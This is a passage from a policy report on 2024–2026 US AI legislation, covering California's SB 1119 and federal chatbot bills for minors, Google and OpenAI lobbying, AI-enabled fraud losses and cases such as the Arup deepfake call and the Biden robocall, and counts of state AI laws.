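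Legislators disagreed more about who should enforce the rules. Oregon's SB 1546, which passed in March 2026, lets injured users sue, while several bills modelled on it restricted lawsuits or left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Businesses have long argued that private suits encourage excessive or frivolous litigation. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, replied in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that attorneys general in many states have to ask for money before they can act. Private suits can also inform the public, since most of what it knows about how chatbots treated suicidal teenagers came from families' lawyers.

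Age verification divided the parties at first. Republican-led states had passed most of the earlier laws requiring pornography sites to check ages, while Democrats were more inclined to write duties like those in SB 243, which apply once a company knows that a user is a minor. By the end of 2026 the split was much less clear. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) reports that Colorado, where Democrats hold the legislature and the governorship, requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. California now has a similar requirement. In Congress, a bill with mandatory age checks passed a Senate committee unanimously.

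### Adam's Law

Newsom kept his promise on 10 September 2026, when he signed SB 1119, popularly called Adam's Law in honour of Adam Raine. The law takes effect in January 2027, and most of its duties start that July. Eichen and Leong, lawyers at the firm ZwillGen, explain that it replaces SB 243's rules for minors with a far longer list.

The law first closes the gap left by the word "knows" by requiring operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. On phones and computers, operators will mostly rely on a signal from the operating system, which asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account and passes on only an age bracket. They will need another method for people who use a chatbot through a web browser. The attorney general's proposed rules would allow face scans, government ID and cryptographic proofs that reveal only whether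 the user is a minor. Letting users state their age would not be enough.

Operators that admit children must then assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. They have to consider physical, financial and severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination, and record what they did to reduce each risk. They must also publish a child safety policy and submit to independent audits. By default, a child's chatbot will not remember earlier conversations. The law limits how long minors can chat, and companies could be liable for failing to act on signs of danger, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

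The June 2026 version capped a child's use at one hour per conversation and two hours a day, unless a parent changed the settings. Operators could not let chatbots claim to be conscious, discourage a child from confiding in an adult, or ask for gifts. It required annual audits, with confidential reports to the attorney general. Penalties ran up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

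Legislators loosened at least one duty before the bill passed. The June version required operators to notify a linked parent within 12 hours of a substantial risk to the child. Under the signed law, an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide can either notify the parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reported that operators would have to alert parents, but Eichen and Leong describe a choice. Allowing that choice may be wiser, since some children are in danger because of their parents.

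SB 1119 gives Californians much of what the original AB 1064 would have offered, a year later and in more detail. California's narrow law came first and the broader one passed within eleven months, which is some evidence against Leicht's 2025 fear that narrow rules would use up the momentum for anything better.

### Bills in Congress

No federal chatbot law has followed. Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 with Richard Blumenthal and other senators from both parties. The bill would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, require age verification and make chatbots regularly disclose that they are not human. Companies could face criminal penalties. The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026), but the full Senate does not seem to have voted on it by mid-November.

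That April, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Brian Schatz introduced the CHATBOT Act, which would require companies to offer "family accounts" that let parents control how their children use chatbots. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) called it an early test of whether Congress could write rules able to survive the First Amendment challenges that had defeated many state laws on children's online safety. The bill fits the preference for narrow remedies that Cruz had shown with the Take It Down Act.

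The House went furthest, passing the KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) in June 2026 after the bill's leading negotiators, one from each party, reached agreement on 22 June. The package on children's online safety includes rules for chatbots, a requirement for crisis protocols and public education about AI. Several senators called it "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own, as Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported. ITIF complains that the package's duty to prevent harm to minors is so vague that it would invite expensive lawsuits. Both complaints could be fair, because a vague duty can be expensive to comply with and hard to enforce.

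The SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) comes closest to frontier regulation. Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff unveiled it on 23 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* would require a company to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to children, again before offering any materially different version, and every year after that. Each year, an independent auditor would test the chatbot through controlled accounts, partly by trying to make it misbehave. The company would send the audit report to the FTC and publish a summary. Employees who reported dangers to children would have legal protection against retaliation.

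The bill would leave in place any state law that protects users at least as well, and complying with the bill would be no defence in court. Failing to maintain a required safeguard would cost $1,000 per violation for each user, so one failure affecting a million child users could cost a service $1 billion. SB 1047, which opponents attacked as a threat to the industry, would have capped the penalty for a first violation at $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing.

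The audit rules need more work. The company must pay for its own audit, but the auditor may not take money from any chatbot provider during the audit or in the three years before it. Read literally, these rules leave no way to pay the auditor.

By 17 November, senators who wanted to pass online safety legislation before the session ended were looking to the annual defence bill. Its online safety measure was a proposal by Hawley and Richard Durbin to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*. Bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Apart from the House's vote on the KIDS Act, chatbot bills took up little floor time in either chamber, so they cannot have kept many frontier bills from a floor vote. They may have taken up hearings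 and staff time, which are harder to trace.

### Google and the state bills

Soon after Oregon passed SB 1546, similar bills were moving in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. Transformer compared them in March 2026 and found that they shared Oregon's structure but had new provisions that favoured companies. All except Georgia's exempted chatbots within another service, which could have let Meta and Google avoid the rules for some popular products. All six limited victims' lawsuits and narrowly defined when a company had to treat someone as a minor. In Arizona the rules covered only "an account holder who is a minor", so a child who used a free chatbot without an account would have had no protection.

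Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered questions about the exemptions. Six months later, McQue (2026) reported in an NPR investigation, *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, that Google was helping to draft such laws while pushing for loopholes. NPR found that technology companies were trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products.

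The industry describes this as ordinary participation. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been "consistent on what they want to see" in each provision. He objected to Hawaii's rules because they might force companies to check users' ages or collect too much data about them. Similar wording in six states makes some coordination likely, but it doesn't show who wrote the first draft.

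Companies also did not get everything they wanted. Colorado eventually required age estimation for all publicly available conversational AI, the kind of duty Bagchi had warned against. In March, Nebraska's bill seemed unlikely to pass, and the state adopted its crisis protocol through a different bill.

### OpenAI's ballot measure and its coalition

California lets voters pass laws directly, and after the AB 1064 veto, Common Sense Media and OpenAI each prepared a ballot measure on children and AI. On 9 January 2026 they merged the two into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the combined text, which would require age assurance, give parents controls, and ban child-targeted advertising and simulated romance. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* noted that the partnership was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists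 had fought Common Sense Media's bill only months earlier.

Other advocates opposed the measure, and in March a coalition that included the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sent a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw it. EPIC (2026) argued that the measure's protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that it would set a dangerous precedent. "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," the coalition wrote. The two sponsors put the measure on hold.

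Lawyers working for OpenAI also founded a group called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, which asked child-safety organisations to endorse the company's policy proposals without telling them that OpenAI was behind it. At least two withdrew when they found out, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, which draws on reporting by the *San Francisco Standard*. Wilkins thinks OpenAI wanted to head off stricter state laws, an interpretation that the secrecy makes more plausible.

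After the campaign for the ballot measure ended, SB 1119 built on the measure's framework, and OpenAI endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. Altman had reportedly reached out to Newsom, but Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* found it unclear whether he had any part in changing the bill's text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly in the week before. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI said it supported the bill because the bill recognised that "AI is not social media" and preserved teenagers' access to educational features, including responsible uses of memory.

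### Testing the substitution hypothesis

There is good evidence that companies tried to replace strict child-safety rules with milder ones. Google backed bills with exemptions, and OpenAI opposed AB 1064 and then sponsored its own measure. Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* had already suggested in 2025 that some companies were tightening their own policies, possibly to prevent federal regulation.

The substitution hypothesis is the larger claim that companies do this to relieve pressure for broader rules, including those on frontier models. None of these episodes shows that motive. The exemptions that Google favoured would have reduced the burden of the chatbot laws, so a company would want them even if nobody had proposed a frontier law. OpenAI could likewise be expected to oppose AB 1064, because the bill might have closed its product to minors.

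Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* supports national rules on chatbots for minors, such as a ban on gamified rewards and a protocol that pauses conversations about self-harm and directs users to help. It also proposes a special regulator for frontier AI. Google may prefer a regulator whose powers it has helped to design. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* criticises the plan for treating frontier dangers as exceptional while leaving other harms largely to existing law. If that is right, Google was offering lawmakers a new institution for catastrophic risk and less for present harms, which is almost the reverse of substituting present harms for catastrophic risk.

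OpenAI's conduct is harder to interpret. The hypothesis predicts narrow rules close to what companies already do, and parts of SB 1119 fit that prediction, since OpenAI had launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two weeks before the bill passed. But the law also requires audits and risk assessments, which open a company to outside scrutiny. If OpenAI backed the bill in the hope that a child-safety law would keep such requirements out of California, the bill did the opposite.

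### Age checks, privacy and access

The main objection to strict chatbot laws is that protecting children requires checking everyone's age. ITIF points out that ID checks force adults to reveal who they are and exclude people without ID. Software that estimates age from a face is less intrusive, and ITIF cites one leading service that correctly classifies 99.3 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds, which would still misclassify about 7,000 in every million. That figure doesn't count adults whom the software mistakes for children, who would have to prove their age some other way.

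ITIF would prefer a "child flag" that parents can switch on once for each device. California's age signal is fairly similar, although the operating system must ask every user. In response to the privacy objection, supporters of such a system note that apps receive an age bracket but no identity. They also argue that without it companies can ignore children they strongly suspect are there, which Jaisimha, quoted in Transformer, calls a "technical loophole". The supporters have the better argument for phones, but ITIF's worry is still serious for browsers, where face scans or ID may be necessary.

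Public Knowledge, a Washington group that works on free expression and access to technology, argues in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that the GUARD Act's definitions are broad enough to ban minors from almost any chatbot, including those they use for homework. It adds that a company that excludes minors would have little reason to make its product safer for anyone else. ITIF stresses that some teenagers have nobody but a chatbot to talk to at night, and that parents who can read a child's chats may not act in the child's interests.

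Some advocates agree with much of this. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model for state legislators, would hold companies responsible for defective chatbots whatever the user's age, as manufacturers are for a charger that starts a fire. The bill would cover the adults whose families have sued OpenAI. Other advocates still want tighter limits on what children can use. A teachers' union asked California to prohibit chatbots that simulate friendship or affection with a child, and two child-advocacy groups preferred a New York bill based on the language of AB 1064.

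ITIF also calls "sycophancy", the habit of flattering and agreeing with users, a scapegoat. It worries that laws against sycophancy could apply to a chatbot that says "please", and it cites a study in *Science* that found people prefer sycophantic models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes what appears to be the same study as finding that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more certain that they were right. The June text of SB 1119 restricted only flattery that served to increase engagement and was likely to impair the user's judgement, so it would not have restricted ordinary politeness.

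The constitutional objection is less settled. ITIF expects time limits to face First Amendment lawsuits, and thinks letting governments decide which content is harmful to children would probably violate the amendment. The committee's staff reply that a chatbot's output is not protected when no person chose what it would say, and that most of what the bill forbids would be unlawful if an adult said it to a child. This argument is stronger for sexual content than for a two-hour limit, which also cuts off harmless conversations.

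### Tools that would also serve against catastrophic risk

SB 1047 relied on published plans, testing, audits and incident reports. Some chatbot bills use the same tools:

| | Published plan | Assessment before release | Outside audit | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** (vetoed 2024) | Safety and security protocol | Tests for critical harm | Every year | Safety incidents, within 72 hours |
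| **New York companion law** (2025) | No | No | No | No |
| **SB 243** (2025) | Suicide protocol | No | No | Yearly count of crisis referrals |
| **SB 1119** (2026) | Child safety policy | Yes | Yes | Public incident reports, in the June text |
| **GUARD Act** (pending) | No | No | No | No |
| **SAFE KIDS Act** (pending) | Child safety policy | Yes | Every year | Incident reports to the company and the FTC |

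The chatbot bills resemble SB 1047, but the resemblance is only limited evidence that the effort behind that bill was redirected into them. The SAFE KIDS Act and the June text of SB 1119 list almost word for word the same factors that a risk assessment must cover, including "known vulnerabilities of children" and "empirical data from actual use". Both bills probably descend from the ballot measure that Common Sense Media wrote and OpenAI backed, rather than from SB 1047. Separately, in December 2025, 42 attorneys general concerned about chatbots that flatter or delude their users had asked AI companies for safety tests before release, independent audits, public incident logs, recall procedures and protection for whistleblowers. Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, supported SB 1119 and asked for it to be stronger, so people from the frontier debate were involved, but they don't appear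 to have designed the bill.

The tools would also need new triggers to do much about catastrophic risk. The duties in SB 1119 and the SAFE KIDS Act begin when a company offers a chatbot to children, but before then a model could be stolen or could help its developer's staff with something dangerous. Auditors under the SAFE KIDS Act would need expertise in child development, which wouldn't help them judge whether a model can assist with a biological weapon. Under SB 1119, a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids the risk assessments and audits, however capable its model is.

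## AI fraud: large losses and few new laws

Sexual deepfakes and suicides linked to chatbots both led to new laws within about two years of the first widely known cases. AI fraud has been in the news since early 2024 and costs Americans hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but lawmakers have mostly left it to statutes older than generative AI. If harm to real victims were enough to produce AI laws, there should be many more laws on fraud.

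### How much money people lose

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26 percent more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Complaints that mentioned AI made up $893 million of this, or 4.3 percent:

| | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
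|---|---|---|---|
| **Investment scams** | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| **Business email compromise** | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| **Fake technical support** | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| **Romance and family-emergency scams** | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| **Government impersonation** | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| **All internet crime** | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

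Investment scams accounted for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Scammers use AI to write thousands of different conversations quickly and to fake endorsements from celebrities and chief executives. Victims lost much less, a little over $5 million, to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a frightened relative.

The $893 million figure is rough. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" if it mentions AI at all, which could include one about a fake "AI trading" fund whose organisers used no AI. Undercounting is probably the larger error, because many victims can't tell that AI wrote the messages they received. The FBI did not record the label for older victims before 2025, so there is no trend to measure, at least for that group.

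The FTC's separate count put reported fraud losses at about $16 billion in 2025, up about 25 percent. That includes $3.5 billion lost to scammers posing as a business, a government agency or someone else the victim trusted. The FTC did not estimate how much of the total involved AI. Its total should not be added to the FBI's because the two may count some of the same losses. The FTC's database includes reports from nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. An FTC official told the newspaper that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses.

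Larger figures for AI fraud are estimates or forecasts. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. Its estimates for all online crime and for cryptocurrency are also about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by the same number to allow for unreported losses. If so, the $6.3 billion estimate adds no information about AI fraud beyond the FBI's figure.

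The consulting firm Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Losses reported to the FBI would have to nearly double in two years to reach $40 billion, and so far few of them are labeled as AI-related.

### The Arup video call

Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, employs more than 18,000 people. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and asked for a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first. He then joined a video conference in which deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues all gave the same story.

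Over a week he made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million). Police received a report of the theft on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). They did not name the company, and the public learned only in May that it was Arup.

Seeing and hearing the sender is a sensible way to check a suspicious message, but in this case it deceived him. Arup said that nobody had compromised its internal systems and that the loss had not affected its financial stability. The theft was nearly as large as the total losses from AI-related business email fraud that American companies reported to the FBI in 2025. However, it was a weak focusing event for legislators because the victim was a large company that said its finances were stable, the crime took place in Hong Kong, and fraud was already illegal there.

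### The Biden robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of likely Democratic voters received a phone call in which what sounded like President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote a script that included Biden's catchword "malarkey" and emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, on the morning of 20 January. Little more than an hour later, the magician sent back two recordings made with software from the company ElevenLabs, for which he charged $150.

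A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls. Kramer deliberately chose the caller ID, which showed the phone number of a former state party chair who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name on the ballot. Nobody lost money, so this was not fraud in the everyday sense, but the FCC found that Kramer had meant to defraud people of their vote. He later testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI.

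The authorities and private plaintiffs pursued him in three ways:

- **The FCC** fined him $6 million in September 2024 for sending a false caller ID, under a law from 2009. That offence does not depend on what the caller says, so Kramer would have committed it with a human impressionist too.
- **New Hampshire** prosecuted him on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 charges of impersonating a candidate. The defence argued that the recording never named Biden, that Biden was not a declared candidate, and that the national party had not sanctioned the primary. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer of everything, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*.
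- **The League of Women Voters and three voters** sued. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) found Kramer liable under the Voting Rights Act of 1965, the federal robocall law and two state laws on political calls. It recommended $7,500 for each voter, although all three had recognised the fake and voted anyway. A district judge accepted the recommendation, according to The Laconia Daily Sun.

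None of the laws in the civil case mentions AI. But Kramer never appeared in court, so the judges took the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and the case did not test how well those laws apply to cloned voices. He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine, and by December 2025 he planned to defy the court's order as well, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

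### Old rules applied to new tools

On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the robocall, the FCC ruled unanimously that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under the existing robocall law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. With some exceptions, that law forbids calling a home with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed to it. The law firm Goodwin (2024) noted that the ruling clarified the law without extending what it prohibits. AI voices in robocalls remain legal under the same restrictions as other recorded calls, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), although headlines announced that they were now illegal.

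The FCC had begun this process before the robocall. It asked for public comment in November 2023, and 26 state attorneys general urged it to act in January, Fortune (2024) reported. The agency could move fast because it had a solution ready, as Kingdon's theory would predict. People who receive illegal calls can sue for up to $1,500 per call, which may deter a telemarketer but would do little to deter a thief who is already risking prison. The ruling also concerns phone calls, so it would probably not have applied to Arup's video conference.

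The same month, the FTC finished a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule lets the FTC sue impostors in federal court, recover victims' money and seek civil penalties. By mid-2026 the FTC had brought a dozen cases and won over $70 million in redress, about 2 percent of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone. The cases it lists involve fake tax services, health insurance and debt relief, and it doesn't mention AI in describing any of them.

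In February 2024 the FTC also proposed extending the rule to impersonation of individuals, citing AI deepfakes. A second proposal would have made companies liable for supplying goods or services that they knew, or had reason to know, would be used in illegal impersonation. Legal Dive noted that this could include makers of AI tools. This second proposal was the closest thing in fraud policy to the developer duties in SB 1047 and the chatbot bills. That December the FTC decided not to proceed with the liability proposal "at this time", but it planned a hearing on extending the rule to individuals. In 2026 the agency still described the rule as covering impersonation of businesses and government, so it appears not to apply to a scammer who clones a daughter's voice.

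### State laws and federal bills

Most states have passed laws on sexual deepfakes, but the few state measures that apply to AI fraud mostly adjust older rules. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a company accused of breaking consumer-protection law cannot defend itself by blaming generative AI. A California law of the same year, AB 2905, requires prerecorded calls to disclose an AI-generated voice, though criminals will not comply. In 2025 California added AB 316, which stops developers and users of AI from arguing in a civil case that the system caused the harm autonomously.

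Texas went further in 2025 with SB 2373, which creates civil and criminal liability for using AI-generated media to exploit people financially. Even this law also covers ordinary phishing messages, because the legislature was as concerned with the theft as with the technology.

Congress does not seem to have passed a law specifically on AI fraud by early December 2026. In September the House passed the Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception (GUARD) Act, which is unrelated to Hawley's chatbot bill of the same name. The House bill would let local police spend existing federal grants on fraud investigations, including analysts and software for tracing stolen cryptocurrency. Reddick (2026) explains in *House passes bill to equip local law enforcement with scam-fighting tools* that victims complain their cases are too small for federal investigators and too complicated for local ones.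 The bill is a sensible response to that complaint, and it would help whether or not the scammer used AI.

The Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill on unauthorised deepfakes in June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The bill would require online platforms to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed. That might help a doctor whose face appears in a fake advertisement, but not someone deceived by a deepfake in a private phone call.

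### Why fraud produced so few AI laws

The simplest explanation for the small number of new laws is that fraud was already illegal. Prosecutors don't need a new offence to charge someone who steals $25 million over a video call, whereas the law on sexual deepfakes had gaps before the Take It Down Act. The FCC ruling and Utah's law both rest on the idea that existing rules still apply to AI.

This explains the lack of new crimes quite well, but legislators sometimes pass new laws even when existing ones cover the conduct. Many states have passed laws on deepfakes in political campaigns, even though Kramer's critics found several older statutes to use against him. His acquittal also shows that a jury may not convict even when a law seems to fit the case. For fraud victims, the main difficulty is getting their money back, and proving that a crime took place seldom achieves that.

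Another possible explanation is that fraud victims are less visible or less sympathetic than teenagers. This fits Arup, which stayed anonymous for months and could absorb the loss, but it fits older people poorly, because they have a Senate committee devoted to their problems. At the committee's hearing on AI fraud on 29 July 2026, Deborah Del Mastro, a Californian, testified that scammers had cloned her daughter's voice and kept her in fear for five and a half hours. "It was absolutely her voice," she said, according to IANS's *AI Scams Threaten Seniors* (2026). Senators proposed a national anti-scam strategy. If research on identifiable victims is a good guide, her testimony should help such a bill, but it came two and a half years after the Arup theft.

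AI's role is harder to see in most fraud cases than in fake nudes, where the AI-made picture is itself the injury, or in the chatbot cases, where families have the logs. A person who loses their savings to an investment scam over several months may never learn whether AI wrote the messages. Politicians can therefore easily overstate AI's role. The committee's chairman, Rick Scott, opened the July hearing by saying that Americans over 60 had lost $7.7 billion to scams in 2025, according to Prokerala's *US Senate warns AI scams threaten senior citizens* (2026). That figure is the FBI's total for all internet crime against this age group. Complaints mentioning AI account for $352 million of it, or less than 5%.

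Many offenders are also beyond the reach of American police. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to these scams in 2025. An American law against AI fraud would do little to stop groups abroad, whereas the boys who made the pictures in Aledo and Westfield attended the same schools as their victims. Legislators therefore have good reason to prefer police funding and public education to new offences. The FBI says one of its operations has prevented more than $500 million in losses since 2024, partly because it does not depend on arrests.

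But if the culprits are out of reach, the case for placing duties on companies within reach is stronger. The Take It Down Act did this with its removal duty. In the robocall case, the phone company agreed to pay while Kramer refused. The FTC's abandoned proposal would have placed similar duties on companies that supply tools to impostors. The fact that offenders are abroad doesn't explain why the FTC dropped it, and neither does the fact that fraud is already a crime, since the proposal was about suppliers.

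The best single explanation for why there are so few new offences is that existing law already covers AI fraud. Beyond that, the fact that AI's role is hidden probably matters more than any lack of sympathy for the victims. The size of the harm explains very little. The FCC issued a ruling within three weeks of a robocall that cost nobody any money, because it was already preparing one, while large losses to investment scams have led to almost no AI-specific law.

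The scarcity of new laws on AI fraud suggests that lawmakers were selective when they turned from forecast harms to real ones after 2023. The AI-related losses reported in 2025 came close to the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California's SB 53, though they were spread over 22,364 complaints. These losses gave lawmakers plenty of reason to act, but they concentrated on sexual images and children, where AI's role was obvious, existing law had clear gaps, and there was a company they could regulate.

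## Counts of bills and laws, 2023 to 2026

Counts of the AI laws that American states passed in 2025 include 20, 73, 144 and 159, because legislative trackers define "AI law" differently. Counts of laws on a single subject are more useful, and they allow a rough test of the displacement hypothesis. If deepfakes and chatbots drew lawmakers' attention away from catastrophic risk, the number of laws on frontier models should have fallen as the number on deepfakes and chatbots rose.

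### Three tallies and their definitions

MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation for hundreds of clients, found fewer than 200 AI bills in 2023, 635 in 2024 and 1,208 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. States enacted 99 of the 2024 bills. For 2025 the firm published three totals. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025), from 21 November, gives 136 laws from 1,136 bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* raises this to 144 laws from 1,208 bills, and the firm's online tracker has 145 laws from the same number of bills. The share of bills that became law was therefore:

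- 2024: 99 ÷ 635 = 15.6 percent
- 2025, November count: 136 ÷ 1,136 = 12.0 percent (MultiState prints 10 percent)
- 2025, year-end count: 144 ÷ 1,208 = 11.9 percent

MultiState estimates that fewer than 15 percent of all state bills become law, so AI bills become law at about the same rate as other bills. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of AI bills rose by 90 percent and the number of AI laws by 45 percent, so bill counts alone overstate the growth in new laws.

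MultiState's definition covers anything that any of its clients might regard as AI policy, including study committees, funding to teach people to use AI, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Of the 144 laws, 27 require nothing of anyone, and only 28 put specific duties on private companies that build or use AI.

*Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a research group that campaigns on child safety, covers a longer period and uses an equally broad definition. It counts 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 that address AI in some way, including budget items for university courses and wildfire forecasting. Hayden took the laws from MultiState and the National Conference of State Legislatures, so his tally is not independent of MultiState's. Subtracting MultiState's figures for 2024 and 2025 leaves 33 laws for 2023, or 41 if the November count is used,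 and either is plausible for a year with fewer than 200 bills.

Hayden wrote the memo to rebut a White House claim that the states were going in 50 different directions. He also wanted any federal law to leave room for stronger state protection of children. Both aims gave him a reason to find consensus. His conclusions about what "Americans want" go well beyond what a list of statutes can show. His motives matter less for the total, which others can check.

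New York University's Center on Technology Policy counts AI as one of eight technology subjects and keeps data centers separate. Its *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024) reported more than 100 AI laws for 2024, and *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, reported 159 for 2025. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), the center's director, Babwah Brennen, counted 109 laws by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 by the same date a year earlier. If the second half of 2026 adds laws in the same proportion as the second half of 2025 did, the year will end with about 143 (109 × 159 ÷ 121).

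Stricter definitions give much smaller numbers. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* included only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and found 210 bills and 20 laws in 2025. The Transparency Coalition (2025) counted 73 laws by late October of that year. CAID (2026), a tracker for Colorado alone, lists 108 bills related to AI, but AI is the main subject of only 38 of them. Counting only those 38 would remove almost two-thirds of the bills, a bigger difference than most of the year-to-year changes that commentators discuss, so comparing years within one tally is much safer than comparing different tallies.

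### The five subjects

No tally covers all five subjects in every year, so the table below combines several. For frontier models, it also uses the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which found laws in three states by October 2026. For algorithmic discrimination, it uses *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) by Engine, a group that lobbies for startups. A dash means these sources give no figure for that year.

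| New state laws | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All deepfakes** | – | – | 65 of 136 laws (year-end count: 67 of 144) | – | MultiState |
| **Sexual deepfakes** | – | – | 50 to 55 for 2023–2025 together | – | Worked out from Hayden |
| **Companion chatbots** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 by 1 July | Babwah Brennen |
| **Fraud using AI voices or media** | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | Hayden |
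| **Frontier model safety** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | MultiState, AEI |
| **Algorithmic discrimination, broad laws only** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0; Colorado replaced its law | MultiState, Engine |

Deepfakes were by far the largest subject, at 48 percent of the laws in MultiState's November count. The category includes fake videos of political candidates as well as sexual images. MultiState divides the 136 laws into 65 on deepfakes, 19 on government use of AI, 26 with no mandates and 26 with duties for companies. It has no group for laws against other misuses of AI, so the 65 probably include a few of those. Two laws on sexual deepfakes, however, are counted in the group with duties for companies.

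Hayden does separate the types of deepfake. He counts 82 deepfake laws in all, with 26 on child sexual abuse material, 29 on sexual deepfakes of adults, 30 on political deepfakes and 2 on telemarketing and scams. These subtotals add up to 87, probably because he counted some laws that deal with two types under both. There are 50 different laws on sexual deepfakes if all five overlaps are between the two sexual categories (26 + 29 − 5), and 55 if none are. Sexual deepfakes therefore account for between 61 and 67 percent of his deepfake laws.

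Hayden's count of 82 is also hard to reconcile with MultiState's figures. If states passed 67 deepfake laws in 2025, only 15 of his would be left for 2023 and 2024 together, yet MultiState describes deepfake laws as by far the most popular kind of the past few years. His count is probably too low, but it is the only one here that separates sexual deepfakes from political ones.

Hayden found only two laws on fraud, California's AB 2905 and Texas's SB 2373. They make up less than 1 percent of the 276 laws, and adding Utah's 2024 Act would raise the share only to about 1 percent.

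Laws on companion chatbots grew fastest. Two states, California and New York, passed them in 2025, and 14 states did so in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. This count also depends on the definition. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists only 12 states, including the two from 2025, which leaves ten new ones. Democrats control six of those ten, the same number as in Babwah Brennen's count, so the disagreement seems to be about Republican states, where he includes "similar laws" that the paper leaves out.

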